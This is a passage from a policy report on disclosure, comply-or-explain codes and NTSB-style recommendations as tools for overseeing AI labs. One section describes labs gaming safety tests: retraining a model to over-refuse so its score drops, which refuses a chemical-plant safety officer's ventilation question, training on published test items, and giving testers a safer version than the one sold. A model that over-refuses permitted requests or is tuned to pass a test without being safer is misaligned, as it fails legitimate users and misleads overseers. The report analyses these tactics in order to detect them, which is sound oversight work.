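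Heese and Leonelli estimate that those tips led to 172 more inspections, which found 845 violations and brought $1.89 million in fines within six months. The rise in tips had faded by then, although Johnson found that better compliance lasted for three years. One possible reason is that a guardrail stays in place after people forget the news story that prompted a company to install it.

### Publicity backed by fines

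OSHA could fine every employer that Johnson studied, which is the biggest problem with applying the results to bodies that can only publish. Companies on both sides of the cutoff had broken the law and been fined, so the comparison shows only what publicity adds to a fine.

Heese and Leonelli's results make the effect of publicity even harder to separate from the threat of enforcement. An employer may worry about workers reading a press release because they might then call OSHA, which can send an inspector and impose a fine. If OSHA could not act on complaints, employers might have feared its press releases much less.

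Fines were probably not the only reason companies improved, though, since inspections were rare and the law capped OSHA's penalties. According to Duke, Michaels said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. This is anecdotal, but it fits Johnson's finding that publicity had a large effect beyond that of the penalties.

A report from a government AI institute, which accuses nobody of breaking a law, would usually affect companies less than an OSHA press release. Its readers may also have less at stake. Factory workers could lose a hand if their employer ignored a missing machine guard, but the victims of AI misuse will mostly be people outside the lab.

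Johnson's evidence is also weaker on how the company OSHA named responded, which is what we most want to know for AI. Facilities with fines just above the cutoff had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below. When Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With only a few hundred of these repeat inspections, the study can neither establish nor rule out a large effect on named companies.

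### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory had less enforcement behind it. Since 1987, factories that handle more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much they release, and the agency publishes the figures. The program doesn't require them to reduce those releases. Bui (2005) notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that there was no formal regulation of toxic emissions as such. Reported releases nevertheless fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994.

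Reporters and investors seem to have noticed the first figures, which the EPA released in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that print journalists were more likely to write about a company if it reported more pollution. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release, after adjusting for wider market movements. That estimate covers 436 companies, according to Case (2001) in *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation*.

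Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies with the largest share price falls later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. As Case explains, these companies weren't necessarily the biggest polluters, because investors already expected large emissions from some companies and reacted most to bad news that surprised them.

This pattern suggests that investor pressure worked, but it isn't an experiment like Johnson's. A company may have surprised investors because it had an unusually dirty year, in which case its emissions would probably have fallen the next year anyway. State regulators may also have been about to put pressure on managers who had neglected pollution.

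Bui found that the share price studies treated each company as a separate piece of evidence, which made their results look more certain than they were. The EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so anything else that hurt polluting industries that day would have pulled many of their share prices down together. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, the fall in share prices was no longer statistically significant.

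Bui also looked at why oil refineries had become cleaner. Much of the improvement was a by-product of binding rules on other air pollutants, since equipment that captures those pollutants can also capture toxic chemicals. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure may have helped, most likely because state and local governments used the inventory's figures to write stricter binding rules.

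Bui's findings cover only refineries, so they don't rule out investor influence in other industries. But they make it hard to credit disclosure with the whole 45 percent. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare. The companies also supplied the figures themselves, and the government barely checked them in the early years.

Some of the improvement may also have been less useful than it looked. Case describes a study of the chemical industry by Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, who found that companies reduced releases at their own sites after their share prices fell but sent more waste elsewhere, so total waste hardly changed. Much of it went to recycling or energy recovery, so the public probably still benefited, but anyone who looked only at on-site releases would have thought the companies were producing much less waste. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel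 found that large firms reduced their total emissions without significantly reducing the particularly harmful ones.

Cohen (2001) points out in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that a company could get off the top of the list by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier. The same chemicals would enter the same river under another company's name. Cohen also warns against assuming that the inventory's success would carry over to other disclosure programmes, because nobody fully understood why it had worked.

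### Restaurant grades

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows looked like a clearer success. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, linked them to higher inspection scores and fewer hospital visits for food-related illness. The hospital finding made the grades a favourite example among supporters of disclosure.

Daniel Ho and two co-authors disputed the health result in 2019, using better hospital data. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades began. Illness fell as the outbreak ended, and it also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed how they graded restaurants. Once they took this into account, they found no good evidence that the cards had reduced food poisoning.

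Their work does not settle whether kitchens became cleaner. Restaurants may have fixed faults that lower scores but rarely make anyone ill, or inspectors may have given higher scores once a low grade could ruin a business. Scores on a published AI test could likewise improve without AI systems causing less harm.

### When publication makes things worse

Publishing scores can harm the people it is supposed to protect, as it did with surgery report cards. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery to help patients choose better hospitals and press weaker hospitals to improve. Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere. After the report cards were published, surgeons and hospitals shifted operations towards healthier patients. Patients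 and hospitals were better matched in some respects, but overall spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

An example with invented numbers shows why a surgeon might be tempted to turn away very ill patients. The surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a one percent chance of dying, and 20 are very ill and have a ten percent chance. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, the death rate falls from 2.8 percent to one percent, although the surgeon is no more skilled and the people who most needed the operation don't get it.

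The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have reduced this temptation. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice frailty that doesn't appear in the records, so surgeons can still improve their scores by avoiding patients they know to be riskier than the records show.

### How a lab could game a safety test

An AI lab could do something similar by making its model refuse too much. Suppose a tester publishes how many of 100 requests about toxic gases a model answers, and the score is 40. The lab retrains the model to refuse almost any question that mentions a toxic gas, and the score drops to two. The model then refuses to tell a safety officer at a chemical plant how to ventilate a room after a leak. Like the sick patients, the officer is worse off because someone else wanted a better score. The tester could expose this by also publishing how many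 of 100 legitimate questions on the same subject the model refuses.

A lab could also train the model on the test. To catch this, the tester might publish 50 of its questions and keep another 50 of the same difficulty secret. If the retrained model answers only one of the published questions but still answers 20 of the secret ones, the lab has taught it to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an engineer with a list of failures and a deadline will naturally work through the list.

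Moving the danger elsewhere, as the chemical companies did with some of their waste, might be the hardest trick to spot. A lab could give the tester its public chatbot while selling businesses a version with weaker filters. The published result would be accurate for the chatbot but wouldn't cover the riskier version. Testers can reduce this risk by stating exactly which version they tested and checking the other ways customers can reach the same model.

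Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that companies can ignore audits or use good results to hide deeper failures. They give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected images of people's faces. A frontier lab could likewise advertise an honest, favorable result on biological weapons risk while its model remained dangerously good at hacking.

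Testers still have reason to publish their results. Some gaming is easy to detect, and a lab that trains only on the published questions may still block the most obvious attacks. But if a tester publishes one score and never changes the test, the score will probably improve faster than safety does.

### What the four cases have in common

| What the public saw | Who could react | How a company could look better without being safer | What happened to safety |
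|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's account of a named workplace's violations and fine | Workers, unions, customers and OSHA itself | Hide hazards during a visit, though inspectors check in person | Compliance improved and serious accidents fell nearby |
| Toxic releases that companies reported themselves | Investors, reporters, communities and state governments | Ship waste elsewhere, sell a dirty unit or misreport | Reported releases fell, but researchers dispute how much disclosure contributed |
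| A hygiene grade in a restaurant window | Diners about to choose a meal | Clean up just for the inspector or benefit from generous marking | Inspection scores rose, but the effect on illness is doubtful |
| Death rates after heart surgery | Patients, their doctors and hospital managers | Avoid the sickest patients | Outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients |

The audience's power to react can't explain these results alone. Diners can react more easily than almost anyone, by walking to the next restaurant, but the health benefit of naming restaurants is doubtful. OSHA's press releases probably worked better because they described specific hazards that an outsider had found, and a company's surest way to stay out of the next release was to remove such hazards. Surgeons, by contrast, could lower their death rates more easily by choosing different patients than by becoming better surgeons.

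For AI, this is a reason to publish specific failures rather than a single overall score. From a finding such as "The filter fails when someone disguises the request as an exam question", a lab knows what to repair and a retester knows what to check. A grade of B for safety is easier for a customer to understand, but the lab could raise it to an A in many ways, some of which would not make anyone safer.

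In all four programmes, the government also had legal power to collect the information or have it displayed, even where the law didn't require companies to improve. OSHA could inspect workplaces, the EPA could demand pollution figures, Los Angeles County could require a card in the window, and the two states could make hospitals hand over their data. Unlike the owners of the Gainesville poultry plant, which OSHA could inspect, a frontier lab can keep its next model away from a government institute until release.

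## Do comply-or-explain codes change conduct or only produce explanations?

A comply-or-explain code puts slightly more pressure on a company than a published finding does, because a company that doesn't comply has to say why. Large British companies have worked under such a code for more than thirty years. They have mostly come to follow it, but the explanations from those that don't have often been poor.

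### How the British code works

In the early 1990s, investors in Britain had good reason to distrust company accounts. The wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck consortium had collapsed suddenly after publishing accounts that looked healthy, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee, chaired by Adrian Cadbury, to examine the problem.

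The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) set out a code of good practice for company boards. For example, the committee wanted every listed company to have an audit committee and no single person to have unchecked control. Companies could depart from the code, but the stock exchange would require each one to state whether it complied and give reasons if it didn't.

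The committee relied on shareholders to pressure companies. It thought a law would set only a minimum standard and encourage boards to follow the letter of the rules rather than their spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies didn't support the code. Companies therefore faced the threat of legislation from the beginning, so disclosure alone may not explain how they responded.

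The FRC now writes the code. Under its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), companies must show how they have applied broad principles but may depart from more specific provisions. For example, a chair should be independent when first appointed (Provision 9) and should leave within nine years of first joining the board (Provision 19).

The duty to report comes from a separate, binding rule, *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report*, issued by Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A listed company must state in its annual report whether it complied with every relevant provision throughout the year. If it didn't, it must name the provisions it didn't follow and give its reasons, but the rule sets no standard for how good those reasons must be.

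Suppose a chair has been on the board for eleven years. The company might explain that the chair is staying for another 18 months to complete a merger and that the search for a successor has begun. Shareholders decide whether that is good enough. They can question the directors, vote against them at the annual election or sell their shares. If at least 20 percent of votes go against the board on any resolution, the code asks the company to find out why and publish an update within six months.

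The FRC has a much smaller role in judging explanations. It reviews the reporting of 100 companies each year, and its *Corporate Governance and Stewardship Mythbuster* says the FRC may write to suggest improvements when a company has explained itself badly.

### Compliance rose

In *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004, when an updated version of the code was in force. They found that compliance rose steadily but that companies often gave standard explanations when they departed from the code. Their earlier version of the paper (2005) gives detailed figures for eight provisions, which they checked in 1,286 sets of company reports.

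Average compliance with each provision rose from 76.7 percent in 1998 to 91.4 percent in 2004. The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90 percent to 44 percent over the same period.

Some of these changes would have cost directors money. The code recommended that their contracts require no more than a year's notice, because a company that dismisses a director early may have to pay for the rest of the notice period. At first 35 percent of companies followed this provision, and by the end 80 percent did. The share with a senior independent director, an outside board member who hears concerns about the chair, rose from 57 to 92 percent.

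The study had no comparison group of similar companies without a code, so it can't show how much of the increase in compliance would have happened anyway. The two largest increases were in areas where the 1992 code had recommended less or nothing, which suggests that the new provisions had an effect. But compliance with those provisions started low, so it had more room to rise.

The choice of companies may also exaggerate the improvement. All 245 were among Britain's 350 largest listed companies at the end of 2003, and the researchers traced them back from that date. Some would have been smaller in 1998, and the very largest companies complied more often, so part of the rise may have come from companies growing. Even so, the code probably caused much of the improvement, because the change was so large in only six years.

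Compliance remained high. In the FRC's *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation*, its director of corporate governance cited a survey of the 350 largest companies in 2014. The survey found that 94 percent followed all of the code's 54 provisions or all but one or two.

These figures measure contracts, appointments and committees, but not whether the companies made better decisions. For example, a company that appoints a senior independent director counts as complying even if that director never challenges the chair.

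### Most explanations were poor

Over the six years, Arcot and colleagues found 1,576 departures from the eight provisions. Companies gave no explanation for 17 percent of these, or about 270, although an explanation was all that was required of them.

Many of the other explanations gave readers almost no information. In 1998 the pest control company Rentokil Initial defended its directors' long contracts as "in the best interests of the company". A year later Reuters said it had no senior independent director because its board considered one "unnecessary at present". Any company could have written either sentence. BBA, by contrast, explained in 1998 that three new outside directors had joined in the past year and that it wanted to let the board settle before choosing a senior independent director.

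An explanation counted as specific if it mentioned something about the company's own circumstances that a reader could verify, whether or not the reason was sensible. Even by that standard, only about two in ten departures had a specific explanation, while about two had none and six had a general statement like Rentokil's.

Companies had little reason to give better explanations. Most repeated the same one every year until they complied. Shareholders didn't seem to care much about the quality of explanations, although paying attention to it might have helped them choose investments. Shares in companies that complied fully or explained departures specifically returned about 5 percentage points more a year than shares in companies with general explanations or none. When two of the researchers compared companies of similar size and valuation, the gap exceeded 12 points.

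Arcot and colleagues argue that if investors had been reading the explanations, they would have closed this gap by selling shares in the companies that explained poorly and buying shares in the others. That is plausible, but the gap is so large that other differences between the companies may have contributed. The researchers acknowledged, for instance, that they hadn't allowed for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while.

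The supermarket chain Morrison ignored six of the eight provisions, had no outside directors and explained its departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently left it alone while business was good. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first outside director in March 2005 and four more by September. By then its shares had fallen far behind the market.

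Morrison's shareholders eventually got what the code recommended, but only after they had lost money. Complying only after harm has occurred would be much worse in AI safety, where some of the harm could be irreversible.

### The same complaints twenty years later

The FRC still complains about the quality of explanations. Its 2023 review found unexplained departures and stock wording, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) says that several companies claimed full compliance despite clearly departing from at least one provision. It also quotes a company that kept a chair despite Provision 9 and explained only that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

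The FRC expects five things from a good explanation. The company should describe the background, give a convincing reason for its alternative, consider the risks and how to reduce them, state whether and when it will comply, and write clearly enough for a reader to judge the case.

In November 2026 the FRC published its first review of reporting under the 2024 code. Of the 100 companies it sampled, 39 had departed from at least one provision, compared with 25 the year before, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Companies most often departed from provisions on the chair's independence and length of service, and on annual board reviews. Some explanations were good, but the quality was inconsistent.

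The rise doesn't necessarily mean that companies are behaving worse. The code had changed, and the FRC looked separately at smaller companies for the first time and found that they departed from it slightly more often. The FRC also wants companies to depart from provisions that don't suit them. Part of the increase may come from companies being more honest about what they do.

Companies also seem to have prepared for Provision 29 before it applied to their reports. The provision makes boards more accountable for managing risk and covers financial years starting in 2026 or later. The FRC (2025) found that more than half of its sample mentioned the provision, and a year later 92 of 100 companies described work to prepare for it. But the FRC complained that companies too often reported what their boards had discussed or decided without saying what changed as a result.

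Investors are partly responsible for poor explanations. In March the FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors, their advisers and companies had come to regard any departure from the code with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even when a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better. A former Standard Life Investments employee makes a similar argument in the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*. Large index funds now own shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to discuss governance with them, so a company that departs from any of the code's 41 provisions risks criticism for little benefit.

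This helps explain why compliance rose much more than the quality of explanations. A fund manager can see in seconds whether a company declares full compliance, but has to think through the company's reasons to judge whether a departure makes sense. Companies therefore feel more pressure to reduce departures than to explain them well. In practice, the British code works rather like a mild rule, which most companies follow because departing from it looks bad.

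All this evidence comes from one country and concerns how boards are organised. Austria and Germany adopted the same basic approach, but companies there have different board structures and ownership patterns, so the results could differ.

### Europe's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union offers AI companies a similar choice. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models.

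Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Signing gives a company a way to show that it complies with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). In return, the company must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk.

Most of the leading Western labs had signed by the time the duties took effect in August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

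Meta still has to obey the Act, and so does xAI on transparency and copyright. A company that hasn't signed the code must show the European Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

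The European arrangement is stricter than the British one. A British company can satisfy the listing rule with a weak reason, and its shareholders may never read it. An AI company that rejects the European code has to convince the Commission that its alternative is adequate, and the Commission has staff to read the answer and can impose fines. It gained those enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies will give it better explanations than British shareholders received.

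A signature also tells us fairly little about what a lab will do. That depends on what it promises in its framework.

### Vague promises in safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

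Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 51 percent. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20 percent but the best practices together would have earned 75 percent. Companies could therefore have made much stronger promises by borrowing from each other's frameworks.

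The scores cover only what the companies had written down at the time. A lab may take precautions that it hasn't published, or fail to keep a promise that earned it a high mark. Scoring also involved judgement, and one of the researchers had led the work the criteria were based on. Another group might have weighted them differently. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the passage it disputes.

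The wording of the promises is a bigger problem than the overall scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including a pause in development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity.

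Comply-or-explain can't work with promises that are too vague to break. British companies are expected to limit a chair to nine years on the board, so anyone who knows when the chair joined can tell whether the company has departed from the limit. But a lab that has promised that it "may consider" a pause keeps that promise whether or not it pauses, so it never has a departure to explain.

Vague wording also causes problems where a law refers to these documents. California, for example, can fine a large developer that violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

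Labs do have a reason for leaving themselves room, since they are writing about models that don't exist yet and a precise limit may turn out to be wrong. The British code deals with this by making many of its provisions precise but letting companies depart from them. The FRC argued in a 2015 statement that this flexibility lets a code set more demanding standards than hard rules could. A lab could likewise publish a strict numerical limit and, if it exceeded that limit, explain why.

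### Rewriting a vague commitment

Suppose a lab has made this promise: "If testing indicates that a model could give severe assistance with chemical weapons, we will apply appropriate safeguards and may consider delaying its release."

The lab could rewrite it as follows: "We will not release a model that gives usable instructions in response to more than 5 of 100 disguised requests for a toxic gas. In the 30 days before launch, an outside tester will run this test once on the version we plan to release, with its safeguards on. If we launch above the limit, that same day we will publish the score, our reasons and a date for meeting the limit."

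| Vague wording | Replacement | What an outsider can now check |
|---|---|---|
| "could give severe assistance" | More than 5 usable answers in 100 | Whether the score is above the limit |
| "testing indicates" | One test by an outsider in the last 30 days | Who tested the model, and when |
| "appropriate safeguards" | The limit applies with the safeguards on | Whether the safeguards work well enough |
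| "may consider delaying" | "will not release" | Whether the model is on sale |
| Nothing about departures | Score, reasons and date on launch day | Whether the lab explained itself |

In the running example, the model answered 40 of 100 disguised requests. Under the original promise, the lab could launch it anyway, call its filter appropriate and say that it had considered a delay, and nobody could prove otherwise. Under the new promise, anyone can see that the result is over the limit of 5. The lab can still launch, but it has to admit departing from its own framework.

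The lab could then give an empty explanation, such as "We believe that this release is in the best interests of our users." In a better one, the lab would say that it had cut the score to 9, that a stricter filter also blocked safety officers at chemical plants, that only vetted businesses would have access for now, and that the tester would return on 1 March. This meets most of the FRC's five expectations and gives reporters and customers a date on which to ask what happened.

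The promise to run the test once also matters, because scores vary by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 8 percent would have about an 18 percent chance of giving five or fewer usable answers in 100 independent attempts. If the lab could run the test three times and report only the best score, the chance of appearing to meet the limit would rise to about 45 percent.

A clear promise can still be too weak. The lab could set its limit at 60 usable answers instead of 5, then launch the model with a score of 40 without having to explain why. Readers could at least compare that limit with other labs' limits, which they can't do with the word "severe". But labs largely choose their own limits, even under the European code, whereas British companies don't write the provisions they report against. An outside body could fix this by setting a common limit and requiring any lab that exceeded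 it to explain why.

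## How often are advisory safety recommendations carried out?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but can't make anyone follow its advice. It has issued recommendations since 1967 and keeps a public record of what happened to each one. That record is probably the best evidence on how often organisations act on official safety advice they are free to refuse. The board counts about four in five of its recommendations as accepted.

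Much of that advice went to government agencies, some of which are legally required to reply. The board came closest to advising an AI developer in 2017, when it asked six carmakers to improve software that helps drive their cars. All but Tesla replied. More than eight years later, the board hadn't marked any of the six as having carried out its advice on monitoring drivers.

### From accident to public rating

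The NTSB sends each recommendation to the organisation best able to act on it, such as a federal agency, a manufacturer or a labour union, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In its letters, the board asks for a reply within 90 days. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford's chief executive what the company had done or planned to do about two recommendations. The board warned that the public can read all such correspondence and that it would treat a reply marked confidential as "nonresponsive".

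Board members then rate the reply, and the rating goes into a public database. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen ratings. This table gives the main ones, with invented examples for the lab whose filter failed when a tester disguised a request for a toxic gas as an exam question.

| Rating | What it means | What the lab might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Open, await response | Every recommendation starts here | Received the letter |
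| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans something that would meet the recommendation | Promised to retrain the filter by the spring |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly | Replied that the filter is good enough |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has finished the work | Put the new filter into the product |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still refuses and the board sees no point in arguing further | Refused again |
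| Closed, no response received | The recipient never replied | Ignored every letter |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that the advice was wrong or unnecessary | Shown that the filter already blocked such requests |

The last rating gives a company an honourable way to refuse a recommendation. Investigators can be wrong, and a company with good evidence can persuade them of that on the public record.

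A recommendation usually stays open for several years. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's controls unscrew in flight. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to make mechanics replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart that component. It also wrote clearer assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. The board closed the three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, although the work was mostly rewriting a manual.

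The board chose this case for a web page that features successes, so it may not be typical. From 1990 to 2023, the board also publicised a "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements that had not yet been made. Several issues stayed on that list for years (Roggow, 2025, *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*).

### An acceptance rate of about 80 percent

Roggow cites a review by Sweedler, a former official in the board's recommendations office. The review covered nearly 9,000 recommendations made to more than 1,250 recipients between 1967 and 1995. Recipients accepted and carried out over 80 percent of them.

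Later figures look almost the same. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* reports an acceptance rate of 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008, and the rate never rose above 82.5 percent in between. Results for single years would normally vary more, so these are probably cumulative rates, which can hide a bad year. If a board had closed 10,000 recommendations with an acceptance rate of 82 percent, and recipients then accepted only half of the next 300, the cumulative rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

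In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, so 88 percent of these 76 were acceptable. Comparing the 67 with the 131 new recommendations issued that year wouldn't give a success rate, because most closures concern advice from earlier years. The board also counts a new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient.

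### What the acceptance rate leaves out

A refusal counts as a failure only once the board gives up and closes the recommendation, which can take a decade or more. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined the board's 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Nearly a quarter of the FAA's recommendations ended with an unacceptable rating or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Another 187 were still open, and the board considered the FAA's response to about a third of these unacceptable.

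In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter and other small for-hire aircraft. It has repeated the request five times, after further accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the eight others on his helicopter in 2020. Recorders might not have saved them. A count of closed recommendations omits this dispute.

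The board also decides what counts as acceptable, and it can be generous. In 2020 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to help develop standards for systems that check whether drivers are paying attention. It wanted NHTSA to then require these systems in new cars with partial automation, in which software steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. By March 2026 NHTSA had done research but set neither a standard nor a requirement. The board still closed both recommendations as acceptable and replaced them with a new one, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both would therefore count as successes in a tally of acceptable closures, although carmakers faced no new rule.

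Recipients may also accept the easy recommendations and refuse the expensive ones. Featherston and colleagues read the FAA's correspondence about recommendations with unacceptable ratings and found the word "cost" in 90 cases. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the agency has to show that a rule's benefits justify its cost, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. Some refusals may therefore be reasonable. But if most accepted measures were cheap, such as adding a page to a maintenance manual, the acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether a company would delay a profitable product.

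These totals also combine companies with public agencies. An agency has no sales to lose by agreeing with the board, and it has to justify itself to Congress. Its record could be better or worse than a company's, so the rate of about 80 percent is a poor guide to what AI developers would do.

### When recipients have to reply

American law requires the Department of Transportation and its agencies to respond to the NTSB's safety recommendations. The department's Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) acknowledges this duty in *NTSB Safety Recommendations*. An archived copy lists 29 open recommendations to the agency. The board considered 18 of the agency's responses acceptable and six unacceptable, and hadn't yet rated the other five.

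Private organisations have no such duty. In 2020 the board asked SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for cars, to work with NHTSA on standards for monitoring drivers. The society never replied, and in March 2026 the board closed the recommendation as unacceptable.

But an agency that has to reply to a recommendation does not have to agree with it. In 2017 the board asked the Transportation Department and NHTSA to make carmakers record standard data about automated driving systems, so that investigators could tell what the software was doing before a crash. NHTSA answered in 2020 that it was researching the subject. It later planned to consider a rule but dropped the plan in 2025, and the next year the board closed the recommendations and classified the response as unacceptable. The European Union has required new car models to record this kind of data since July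 2022.

Other advisory bodies have stronger rights to an answer. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises on safety at the sites where the United States builds and maintains its nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Energy, who has the authority to fix the problems the board identifies, must state publicly whether the government accepts each recommendation. The secretary must then produce a plan for carrying out any accepted recommendation and explain any final rejection to Congress.

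The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and toxic leaks at industrial plants. The Clean Air Act gives the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department 180 days to answer the board's recommendations. Plant owners don't have to answer, although they can often make repairs much faster than an agency can write a rule.

In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to anyone with the power to reduce that risk, such as a hospital, a ministry or a private company. The recipient must reply within 56 days, saying what it will do and by when, or explaining why it will do nothing. There is no fine for failing to reply, and the coroner has no power to check whether the recipient did what it said it would.

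A duty to reply should help because someone in the organisation has to read the recommendation and decide what to do about it, so a busy company can't just forget about it. Outsiders can also test the reply. If a company says a fault is too rare to matter, a reporter or a victim's lawyer can compare that claim with later accidents.

The British governance code shows that a company can easily satisfy a duty to explain itself with an empty explanation. The NTSB partly avoids this problem by rating each reply, so readers who don't understand the engineering can see when independent experts were unconvinced. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have no power to require a reply, though some proposals would give AI evaluators that power.

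### Six carmakers and one missing reply

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, hit a truck crossing a highway in Williston, Florida, and the car's owner died. It was the first fatal crash in the United States involving such a system.

After investigating, the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers with similar systems. It asked them to stop drivers from using the software in conditions it wasn't designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. At the time, their cars judged attention only from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. The board sent the recommendations to Tesla on 28 September 2017, according to Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*.

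Five of the six companies replied within 90 days, and the board rated their replies acceptable (techyes.pages.dev, 2021). They included BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's Autopilot And NHTSA's Investigations Just Got Blasted By The NTSB*. Tesla sent no official reply, but it did make Autopilot warn drivers more often when they took their hands off the wheel, a small step towards what the board had asked for.

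Casper and colleagues' rule for counting AI labs' responses would have excluded this change, because Tesla didn't attribute it to the board. Even with the extra warnings, the car couldn't detect whether a driver with one hand on the wheel was reading a phone.

Tesla argued that limits on where Autopilot can operate don't apply to a system that assists a driver, because the driver decides where it is safe to use, according to all-global-news.pages.dev's *NTSB Chair Urges Elon Musk to Redesign Tesla Autopilot*. This argument is weak if drivers predictably misjudge the system, and the NTSB repeatedly found that they did. In March 2018, a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, after playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was steering.

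Tesla's relations with the board got worse during that investigation. Companies normally take part in the board's inquiries as official parties, but SlashGear reported that the board removed Tesla from this one for revealing details of the crash before the official report. The board's chair, Homendy, recalled in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles* that another person died in March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash that closely resembled the one in Williston.

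In 2020 the board repeated its advice on monitoring drivers and also asked NHTSA, which can order recalls, to investigate whether Autopilot was unsafe. NHTSA (2020) replied in June that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted". It noted that drivers must stay attentive when using such systems, which was close to Tesla's own position. It asked the board to close the recommendation as reconsidered.

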